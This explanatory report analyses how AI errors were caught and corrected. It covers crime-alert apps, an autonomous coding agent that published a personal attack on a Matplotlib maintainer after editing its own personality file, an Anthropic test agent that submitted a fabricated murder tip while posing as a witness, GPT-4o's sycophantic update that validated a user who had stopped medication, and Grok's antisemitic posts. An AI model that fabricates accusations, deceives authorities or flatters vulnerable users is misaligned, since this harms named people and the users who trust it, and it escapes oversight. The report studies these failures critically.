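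Readers are poor monitors of rare errors. If 20 million phones each summarised 10 news alerts a day and one summary in 100,000 reversed a fact, the software would produce 2,000 false headlines a day. The average user would see one about every 27 years, so most users could truthfully report that the feature had never misled them.

A headline is already a summary, which a journalist has written and an editor has usually checked. Shortening it again saves the reader a few words but replaces a checked version with an unchecked one. This is a better objection to Apple's feature than the one from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, which wanted Apple to keep it off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard that no news organisation meets either.

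### Crime alerts from police radio

CrimeRadar, an app from Scoopz, transcribes emergency radio traffic, summarises it with a model, and publishes the summaries on a map and in push notifications. Cowboy State Daily's *AI Dispatch App Reports Man Killed At Gillette Apartments* (2026) reports an estimated 4.6 million Android downloads for the app.

On 9 December 2025 a kindergarten pupil in Streetsboro, Ohio, accidentally pulled a fire alarm. An app published a report that began "Firearms discharged at elementary school". Streetsboro's police chief stamped "fake" in red across a copy of the report and posted it on Facebook. The mayor, Glenn Broska, said the post had prevented a panic.

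CrimeRadar's software transcribed "fire alarm" as "firearm" in one of two emergency calls about a Streetsboro elementary school and published a summary of each call, according to News 5 Cleveland's *CrimeRadar admits report of shots fired at Streetsboro elementary school*. Users flagged the false report of shots fired the next day, and the software then deleted it automatically. In a statement to the station, the company admitted what it called a serious transcription error. It apologised, said it had improved its audio processing, and promised a way for agencies and residents to submit corrections.

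The two summaries described different emergencies at the same school, which was a warning sign. A rule to hold back the more serious of two conflicting reports until someone had listened to the recording would have caught the error.

A simpler check, looking up county names in a list, would have worked in Columbia, Missouri, where the app falsely reported on the same day that a teenager had been shot downtown. Police chief Jill Schlude found that it had attributed the shooting to dispatches from three counties, none of them in Columbia's jurisdiction. KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025) reports that the alert also mentioned a "Genevieve County", which doesn't exist in Missouri.

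Other errors came from a lack of context. In Bend, Oregon, an officer's radio message about "Shop with a Cop", a charity event in which police take children shopping for toys, became a report that someone had shot an officer. A police spokeswoman quoted in Futurism's *Radio Slop* said such alerts were frightening for officers' families. In Waco, Texas, an app combined traffic from two radio channels and reported a training exercise as a shooting that injured an officer, according to KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*.

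#### Why false alerts are so often alarming

False positives are as much of a problem here as in the search for threats in private chats, because serious crimes make up a tiny share of radio traffic. Suppose a town has 20,000 routine transmissions a month and one about a real shooting. If the software mistakes one routine transmission in 4,000 for a shooting, it will publish five false reports of shootings for every true one, even though it handles 99.975% of routine transmissions correctly.

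According to Cowboy State Daily, *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription system on more than 13,000 audio clips. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions included harmful material such as violence or false associations, or roughly four harmful inventions per 1,000 clips. The study does not establish CrimeRadar's error rate, because the app may use a different system and police radio has poorer sound and more jargon than most recordings.

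Better transcription would remove only some of the errors, because an accurate transcript of a wrong first report still produces a false alert. Dan Maul, a sheriff's lieutenant in Campbell County, Wyoming, said that officers often pass on what a frightened or mistaken witness has told them, and that the details change once deputies arrive.

#### The company's checks

CrimeRadar told Athol Daily News that it verifies addresses automatically, screens posts with other AI systems, and sends particularly sensitive incidents, such as those involving children, to human reviewers. If a report receives enough negative feedback, the software removes it.

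These checks failed in Orange, Massachusetts, on 27 April 2026. The police had radioed for a cruiser to confirm that someone was at the Town Hall, and the app's summary turned the person's name into "shooter at Town Hall". The summary spread to social media, where a dispatcher in neighbouring Athol saw it. Athol's police chief then called his counterpart in Orange, who knew of no shooting. A CrimeRadar spokesperson said that the report had not met the app's escalation criteria for high-stakes incidents and that no user had disputed it. The company has set its threshold wrongly if it excludes a report of a shooter in a public building.

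User feedback is a weak backup for catching false alerts, because people far from the scene can't tell whether an alert is true, and people at the scene may not use the app. Many users give the app five stars, but a user who never learns that an alert was false won't lower their rating because of it.

The rule about children does not seem to have worked either. In October 2026 the app reported that an 11-year-old boy had overdosed and stopped breathing at a school in Albemarle County, Virginia. Medical crews did respond, but the boy had not overdosed and never lost consciousness. If the rule was in force, either nobody reviewed the report or a reviewer approved it.

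#### Who acted, and what it cost

In August 2026 the CrimeRadar app reported a shooting with several victims in Sumrall, Mississippi. Worried residents called the police, and a school asked whether it should lock down. Officers found no victims, suspects or weapons. A dispatch supervisor in Greenfield, Massachusetts, told Athol Daily News that residents who call to check the app's reports can keep dispatchers from emergency calls.

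Some agencies may respond by closing their radio channels to the public. After false fire alerts in Colorado, a spokesperson for one fire district said it planned to switch to a non-public channel, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*. That would stop the false alerts, but residents and reporters would also lose the accurate information.

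Some of the app's reports are useful. In July 2026 it described a disturbance at a Greenfield shop fairly accurately, although it gave a time three hours too early. Laura Haas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, suggested that people turn to such apps because they do not trust officials to tell them what is happening. Police warnings to ignore the apps do not give people the information they want.

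### False claims about named people and local services

People usually stop believing a false alert about a shooting once the police deny it. Errors about a person's character or a charity's opening hours can last longer because no authority is responsible for correcting them.

NewsBreak, a US news app, reportedly published AI-assisted articles with false local and community-service information. Atherton dates the incident to 24 December 2023, but it was not added to the database until mid-2026. Mistakes like these can harm people without the publisher noticing. If an article gave the wrong day for a food bank, people would find it closed and complain to the charity, while the publisher would see only that readers had opened the article.

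A Google AI-generated search summary falsely implicated a Canadian musician in sexual offences, reportedly leading to the cancellation of a concert in December 2025 (Atherton). This kind of error is particularly hard for victims to detect because Google's software writes the summary in response to someone else's search. They may learn of the accusation only when an employer or a concert organiser acts on it.

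Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company, has sued Google for defamation. Co-founder Justin Nielsen says in Ampers' *A Minnesota company takes on the internet's biggest search engine* that people who typed the firm's name saw "Wolf River lawsuit". Google had the case moved to federal court, and Wolf River has been trying to return it to a Minnesota court. There is no reported finding on whether Google defamed the company.

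In another allegation, a Minnesota man says the CrimeRadar app labelled a call for police assistance as a sex crime on 28 May 2026 and left the alert online for two weeks, according to Ground News' summary, *Minnesota man accuses AI crime app of defamation*. No court finding has been reported in his case either. CrimeRadar displays every incident for two weeks, so the alert may have expired without anyone correcting it.

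In cases like these, a private person suing for defamation in the United States must normally show that the publisher was at least negligent. When software writes the sentence, no employee has read it, so the claimant has to argue that the company was careless in releasing the feature or in leaving the text up after a complaint. Section 230, the immunity at issue in the lawsuit over Nylah Anderson's death, probably protects the company less here than it would for a feed, because the company's own model wrote the words.

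### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, recognised the account as an AI agent and closed the submission. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name, as Willison (2026) recounts.

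The post was about 1,100 words long. It accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents were unwelcome, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh has set out the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his site, The Shamblog. He also found obvious factual errors in the post.

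#### Who was watching

The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through its own accounts. It had instructions to find bugs, submit fixes and post regularly on a blog so the operator could read about its work there instead of receiving messages.

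The blog was therefore both the monitoring system and the place of publication, so the operator could not read about a mistake before the public could.

When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said the supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words. After the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and did not shut it down. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the attack.

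Nobody else could watch the agent properly. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did. GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, could see the agent's public activity but not its instructions. Shambaugh, the agent's target, was the first person known to have recognised the problem.

A plain-English text file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to hold strong opinions and not back down. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. One rule forbade the agent from being offensive or leaking private information, but the software did not enforce it. A setting that let the agent draft posts but required a person to publish them would have kept it from publishing on its own, regardless of what the file contained.

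#### How sure anyone can be

The operator's account is anonymous and unverified. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved it at 20%, and the chance that a human posed as an agent at 5%.

His strongest evidence is the timing. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in (The Shamblog). The research and writing also happened too fast for a person working by hand. This shows that software did the work, but the operator could still have given it a short instruction to hit back. 404 Media was also right to urge caution about agents in general, since humans produced much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for AI agents.

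Supervision failed under either of the two likelier explanations. If the operator did not order the attack, nobody checked an accusation against a named person before it went public. If the operator ordered it, the software let them produce a researched personal attack with almost no effort and publish it under a name that could not be traced to them.

#### A second false text about the same man

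Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply, and he thinks it protected his reputation, at least for now. He already understood how such agents worked, which few other targets would.

The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Ars Technica had a reporter and editors, so having people in the process does not guarantee that anyone will check a quotation against its source. Their involvement did make the error easier to correct. Shambaugh notes that readers knew whom to hold responsible for the article, whereas he still does not know who ran the agent.

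#### A fabricated tip about a murder

Even a well-resourced company can lose track of an agent. On 18 July 2026, a model from the AI company Anthropic submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might know about the case. The model was running an automated test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

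Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A common spam filter on the police website had already flagged the tip, so it never reached the centre that would have vetted it. The filter therefore did more to prevent harm than monitoring by the company that ran the test.

Anthropic said this and other incidents in the same review had minimal real-world impact. It shut down the test, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off its model's internet access during internal testing until it could confirm its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The police did not act on the tip, so the case was closer to a near miss. An officer who took it seriously might have questioned an innocent person or contacted the victim's family.

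### False images that sent the authorities the wrong way

People can also give fake images to the authorities. In April 2026, an apparently AI-generated image reportedly misled officials in Daejeon, South Korea, who were searching for an escaped wolf named Neukgu. The AI Incident Database lists similar cases elsewhere. In the Netherlands, fake videos of home intruders allegedly led to dozens of police call-outs in October 2025. In St. Petersburg, Florida, false reports of burglary and sexual battery included a ChatGPT image of a man who did not exist as evidence.

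The makers of image generators could do little to catch these cases by looking at the images, because a picture of a wolf in a street breaks no rule and could illustrate a children's story. It becomes harmful only when someone presents it as a real sighting, so the useful checks come later, when people share the image and the authorities decide how to respond.

The authorities can't ignore a doubtful image, because a child could die if a wolf really is near a school and nobody responds. A wasted trip takes only an hour or two, so it is reasonable to send a team to look. It would be a serious mistake to move every team there and abandon the rest of the search before someone has contacted the sender, asked for the original file and compared the background with the actual street.

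Asking a chatbot whether an image is real is a poor substitute for those steps. In March 2026 Grok reportedly classified a genuine video of Netanyahu as a deepfake, and Grok and Google's Gemini reportedly misidentified an authentic photo of a graveyard in Minab, Iran, as showing an unrelated disaster. An emergency service that relied on such answers could dismiss a real warning.

### How long correction took

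The table compares the cases for which there is a reasonably clear record of the correction.

| Case | Who acted on the error | Who noticed it | Time to correction | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook translation, October 2017 | Police arrested the author | Police, during interrogation | Several hours until his release | Facebook apologised and took unspecified steps |
| Apple summaries, December 2024 | No one in the news coverage | Readers and the BBC | About a month | Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps |
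| CrimeRadar, Streetsboro, December 2025 | No panic, according to the mayor | Local police, then app users | App deleted the report the next day | Company promised better audio processing and a correction tool |
| CrimeRadar, Columbia, December 2025 | Police issued a public warning | Police | Police denial the same night | No change by the company reported |
| Matplotlib agent, February 2026 | Maintainer spent hours on a defence | The maintainer | Public reply the same day; agent ran for six more days | Account became inactive |
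| CrimeRadar, Orange, April 2026 | Athol police rang Orange police | A dispatcher in Athol | No correction in the app; report expired after two weeks | No specific change reported |
| Anthropic agent, July 2026 | No one; the website flagged it as spam | Anthropic | 72 days to discovery, 81 until police knew | Company ended the test and cut internet access in internal testing |
| CrimeRadar, Gillette, November 2026 | No one known | A newspaper | Sheriff's office denial the next day | Company had not replied to the newspaper |

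The quickest corrections came from people who could check the facts directly. The Israeli police could question the author, and police in Columbia had their own records. Apple took much longer because the BBC could prove that a summary was false but could not switch the feature off.

Even a quick correction can come too late to prevent harm. The police corrected their mistake faster than any of the companies did, but the Palestinian man was still detained for several hours. A school that receives a report of gunfire has minutes to decide whether to lock its doors, so CrimeRadar's deletion of the Streetsboro report a day later could not have helped with that decision.

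### What labels and corrections can do

In November 2026 CrimeRadar reported a possible homicide behind an apartment complex in Gillette, Wyoming. Deputies had actually arrested a woman on an outstanding warrant during a traffic stop. The report carried a notice that AI had generated the text and that readers should check it with official sources, but it was also marked "Fatality Report" and gave a place and an exact time. One user commented "WOW". Lieutenant Maul knew of no one besides Cowboy State Daily who had contacted the sheriff's office about it. Readers may have heeded the notice, few people may have seen the report, or people may have believed it and not called.

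When every report carries the same warning, readers cannot use it to identify the false ones. If 95 of 100 reports are accurate, a reader who has found the last 20 to be true will reasonably stop paying attention to the warning. A specific warning would be more useful, such as a note that the word "shooting" came from one unclear transmission and that no second unit had confirmed it. CrimeRadar links each report to the original recording, so careful readers can check it, but people in a hurry are unlikely to listen to police radio before they warn their neighbours.

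Labels also get lost when people copy the text. The false report from Orange spread on social media, where a screenshot or retyped sentence may leave out the notice. Apple's italics had a similar weakness, since someone who only hears about a headline doesn't see them.

Deleting a false report keeps more people from seeing it but doesn't inform those who already have. If 10,000 people receive a false alert about a shooting and 2,000 later see the police denial, the other 8,000 may still believe the shooting happened, even after the app silently removes the alert. CrimeRadar could send the correction as a push notification to the phones that received the alert. In their statements on these cases, none of the companies said how many people saw the false version or the correction.

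Even people who see a correction do not always discard the original claim. They may remember that it was false and still draw on it when they reason about the event, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. A customer who has read that a musician committed sexual offences may still feel uneasy about the musician's concert after learning that the accusation was an error.

Repeated alerts may also change how people see their surroundings. A 2023 study cited by KBIA found that users of neighbourhood crime apps thought local crime was higher than non-users did, even when the crime statistics were identical. The apps may not have caused this difference, since anxious people may be more likely to install them. If the apps do contribute, correcting one false report of a shooting would do little to change an impression built up over hundreds of alerts.

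A vague correction can also mislead readers. Ars Technica first said that its article had not met its standards. Shambaugh worried readers would think the agent had never attacked him, when the actual problem was the invented quotations, so he asked the site to give the specific reason.

The best evidence that corrections help comes from Streetsboro, where the police posted a copy of the false report with "fake" written across it. Residents saw the claim and the denial together, from a source that knew the facts. Broska, a local official, believes this prevented a panic. That can't be tested, but it is plausible because the warning reached people before most of them had acted.

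Where harm follows within minutes, a check before publication is more useful than any label. In the earlier example of a town with six shooting alerts a month, five of them false, a reviewer would need to listen to only six recordings a month. An app that covered 10,000 such towns would have about 2,000 recordings a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 67 hours a day, or roughly nine people working eight-hour shifts. The check would delay news of a real shooting by a few minutes, which could matter to someone nearby. But reviewers could often hear the mistake. The recording from Bend is murky but clear enough to make out "Shop with a Cop".

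## Model updates that went wrong after release: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

A company can also introduce a fault into a chatbot already in use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. Faulty instructions led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in May, in answers about baseball, and to praise Hitler in July. Both companies published explanations.

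### How a chatbot update reaches users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model and train it on ideal responses written by people or other models. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, software rates the responses, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The ratings, called reward signals, cover such things as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves, much as the weights of likes and comments affect what appears in a feed.

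An update often combines many small changes that engineers have tested separately. The combined model then goes through several checks:

- Offline tests run the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert testers talk to the model at length to see whether its behaviour seems right. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety tests look for dangerous answers. In April 2025 the tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
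- A live comparison, or A/B test, gives the new version to a small number of users. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product.

If the results are good enough, the company releases the new version to everyone.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and OpenAI had already given it several such updates. With the April update, the company wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and newer data. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

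Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer that a hired rater lacks.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not publish the reward weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest, discouraging answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 12% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.76 to 0.64. If they make up 36%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.69. Three changes that each shifted 12% of the reward towards agreement could therefore all pass separate tests but make the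 model sycophantic when combined.

This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Besides the ratings, the company cited memory, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

#### The decision to launch

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the live comparison seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

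A New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the version that won a live comparison was known inside OpenAI as HH. Four employees said that people in the comparison liked its answers better and that more of them returned every day. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the Model Behavior team, which handles the chatbot's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

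OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If that is right, its staff had a vague worry and no measurement to support it, but if the newspaper is right, they identified the fault and managers overruled them. OpenAI has an interest in the milder version, and it has not published the testers' notes, which could settle the question.

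Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by former technologists at US enforcement agencies, also cites a Financial Times report, published earlier that April, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. The timing does not prove that the cuts caused the failure. Running the same tests for longer would still not have measured sycophancy, though a larger team might have built a test that did.

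#### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives a model before a conversation begins. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version. This took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

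The prompt change was a stopgap. Outsiders who obtained both versions saw that the old prompt had told ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison (2025) reports that OpenAI ruled out the old line as the cause, and that other observers said it had been there for much longer. Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, had publicly blamed a system message for unintended effects at launch, an explanation that would have misled anyone who relied on it to find the fault.

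Users posted alarming replies from ChatGPT while the update was live. One user had claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth". Another said that after an hour the chatbot was insisting that the user was a divine messenger. These are users' reports, and some people may have been testing how far the model would go, so they are better evidence of what ChatGPT would write than of how many people it hurt. OpenAI acknowledged that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that this raised concerns about mental health.

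The rollback did not remove all of the sycophancy. According to The Decoder, OpenAI returned to a version from March that also had problems. The Star (2025), which carried the same investigation, reports that in March the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. Those emails were a sign of a problem that predated the April update, so reversing the update could not fix it.

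### Why approval ratings miss this kind of harm

Suppose 10,000 users compare an old and a new version of a chatbot, and 5,500 (55%) prefer the new one. Of the 10,000 users, 100 are in a crisis. The old version usually urges these 100 people to talk to a doctor or a friend, while the new one tells them they are right to stop taking their medication. Seventy of them prefer the new version because it agrees with them.

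The test records 70 votes in favour of release. If all 70 had gone the other way, the new version would still have won with 5,430 of the 10,000 votes, or 54.3%. The margin of error is about one percentage point in either direction, so the company could not tell the two results apart. A test on a million users would estimate approval more precisely but would not reveal anything about the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If 1% of them were in a crisis, that would be 5 million people.

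Usage figures have the same weakness. HH did well partly because people came back to it daily, but a lonely or delusional person who had begun to depend on it would also come back daily. OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight than short-term feedback. That would help with users who enjoy a compliment and regret the advice a week later, but less with someone who stays satisfied for months because the chatbot keeps confirming a delusion.

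Live comparisons are still useful for faults that users notice and dislike, such as slow replies or needless refusals. To detect harm from excessive agreement, a company has to identify conversations in which agreement is dangerous and judge the replies by a standard other than user preference. If clinicians read 100 such conversations from each version and found harmful advice in 5 from the old version and 40 from the new, the problem would be obvious even though users had preferred the new version.

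### Grok, May and July 2025

xAI attributes Grok's failures in 2025 to its instructions. It says that at about 3:15am Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the @Grok account on X without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. A user who asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer got an explanation of "white genocide" in South Africa. Another asked how many times the broadcaster HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a rant on the same subject, as SpaceDaily reported.

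The replies continued for a few hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone then deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said the change had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes, and promised extra checks to stop employees altering the prompt without review. xAI also posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, but did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

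xAI had blamed an unauthorised change in February too, as The Decoder (2025) points out. On that occasion, X users found that someone had manipulated Grok's answers so that it would not name Elon Musk as a purveyor of misinformation. Two such changes in about three months suggest that staff could get around the review quite easily.

#### The antisemitic posts

At about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepares @Grok's input before it reaches the language model, and mistakenly added a set of old instructions. xAI later experimented with removing lines to see which ones mattered, and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Grok's instructions in those lines were not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

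If a user in a thread had written something hateful, the instruction to reflect the tone led Grok to reply in the same way, and the instruction to be engaging outweighed its rules against doing so. Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI says its staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled @Grok on X at about 3:13pm. The instructions were therefore live for just over 16 hours, including at least three after the company had noticed the effect. Switching the account off would have stopped the harm at once, and a chatbot that answers questions on a social network is not a service that anyone urgently needs.

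xAI said that its technical staff monitor @Grok, but users did at least part of the monitoring. On the day of the incident, the account posted that xAI had acted "since being made aware of the content" and credited the millions of people on X with helping it find problems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Other people could see ChatGPT's harmful replies in April only if a user shared them.

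#### Disagreement about the cause

xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post quoted by Maginative. The two statements can be partly reconciled, since an instruction may trigger behaviour that a model learned from its training data. But if Musk was right, deleting the old instructions left part of the problem in place.

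xAI had also changed Grok's published prompt over the weekend before the posts. The new text told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as The Verge reported and PolitiFact repeated. In its explanation, xAI blamed a similar line in the old instructions that it had added by accident, and not the one it had added on purpose. It published no test of the new line by itself, so its own account cannot rule out that both contributed.

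The posts also caused a fault in Grok 4, a new model that xAI launched the day after disabling the replies. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt again in mid-July and published the new lines, one of which told Grok to answer from "independent analysis". Deleting a bad post does not remove the screenshots and jokes about it, and a chatbot that searches the web may treat them as facts about itself.

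### What each company disclosed

| | GPT-4o, April | Grok, May | Grok, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the fault was live | Four to five days, including the rollback | A few hours | About 16 hours |
| Cause the company gave | Training changes that together weakened the main reward signal | An unauthorised change to the prompt | A software update that added old instructions |
| Why checks failed, according to the company | No sycophancy test; favourable user results outweighed testers' doubts | Someone circumvented the review | No clear explanation |
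| Important gaps | Reward weights, test results, who approved the launch | The purpose of the change and what happened to the staff involved | The part played by the model and by the new published prompt |
| What outsiders could check | ChatGPT's replies and leaked prompts | Grok's posts and, afterwards, its published prompts | Grok's posts and published prompts, but not the software that added to them |

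OpenAI explained its own decisions better than xAI did. Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin", compared its longer one to a good report on a service outage. In the longer statement, OpenAI identifies the evidence its staff had and admits that they weighed it wrongly. But readers have to trust the company for all of this. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged any independent verification, and asked how the company had notified users who received replies of this kind.

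xAI explained less but gave outsiders more to test. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using the prompts that xAI had published at different times, and could partly recreate how earlier versions answered, according to The Decoder. ChatGPT's critics could not do this properly, because OpenAI did not publish its system prompts.

In the July failure, the faulty lines came from other software, so someone reading the official published prompt would not have known that Grok was receiving them. For outsiders to confirm xAI's explanation, the company would have to publish a record of everything the model received or let an auditor inspect it.

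### What happened to the promises

After the July posts, xAI said it had rerun the threads that triggered the bad replies to confirm the fix, and had added monitoring tools and new pre-release steps. There is little public evidence of how well these work. xAI did not mention the antisemitic posts in its hour-long presentation of Grok 4 (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released the model without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. The new steps did not prevent the abuse of Grok's image editor that began in December.

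OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality or behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give expert testers more influence, add an optional trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. Some of the results of these promises are public.

OpenAI added a sycophancy test within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. In an early comparison with live users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI now checked a random sample of replies for sycophancy as well as counting approval, which filled the gap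 from April.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the same kind of grader produced the test results, a low score may partly mean that the model had learned what the grader scores well. The card gives only the relative reduction in sycophancy in live use. A 69% reduction would leave about 3 sycophantic replies in 100 if the starting rate was 10 in 100, but about 3 in 1,000 if it was 1 in 100.

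OpenAI has also announced at least one small change, as it had promised. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", it told users in advance and said, without giving figures, that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it had not before.

#### Tests in 2026

Later work focused on users whose problems an average score can hide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped with an update in October 2025, and that replies falling short of the company's standards in conversations about mental health fell by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the company was simulating long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which an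 artificial user responds to what the model writes, and checking every reply instead of only the last. Long conversations matter because the effect of a chatbot agreeing slightly too readily in each reply can build up over fifty messages.

For the same model, OpenAI replayed recent conversations with identifying details removed and had the new model write the final reply. This tests a model on real requests before release. But the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the method cannot show how the conversation would have gone with a more flattering model. OpenAI describes the replays mainly as a check for serious deterioration, which would prompt further investigation, a weaker commitment than the promise to block a launch.

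OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor in the simulated conversations. It also describes new alignment tests that can block even internal use of a model. These go further than OpenAI did in 2025 in blocking launches over behaviour, but they mainly address a different danger, that a model will exceed its authority when using software tools.

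Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap, but they aren't the same. A model could handle every simulated crisis well and still tell a user to put his savings into a hopeless business. A test score also can't show whether OpenAI would now let an expert's objection outweigh a successful A/B test, the decision it got wrong before.

OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but kept it available in ChatGPT until February 2026, long after other models had replaced it as the default. By then, it was at the centre of several lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it still scored higher for sycophancy than any other OpenAI model.

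## Chatbot conversations before suicides and in delusions

Families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, and in a few cases over killings, that followed weeks or months of conversation. Many of these lawsuits concern ChatGPT, including its GPT-4o model. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to that model because it flattered users. The software stores both sides of a conversation, so these families often have a fuller record of what the user read than was available at Molly Russell's inquest. No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to a death in the cases described here.

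### Why long conversations are hard to monitor

Filters often score one message at a time. Such a filter would rate "I gave my brother my guitar today" as harmless, and it usually is, but after three weeks of messages about hopelessness, it could be a sign that the user is planning suicide.

A chatbot's safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI admitted this on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued the company. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and let through content they should have blocked.

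A likely reason for the weakening is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After 300 messages in an intimate, despairing tone, the model is likely to continue in that tone, even if it would have answered the same question differently at the start.

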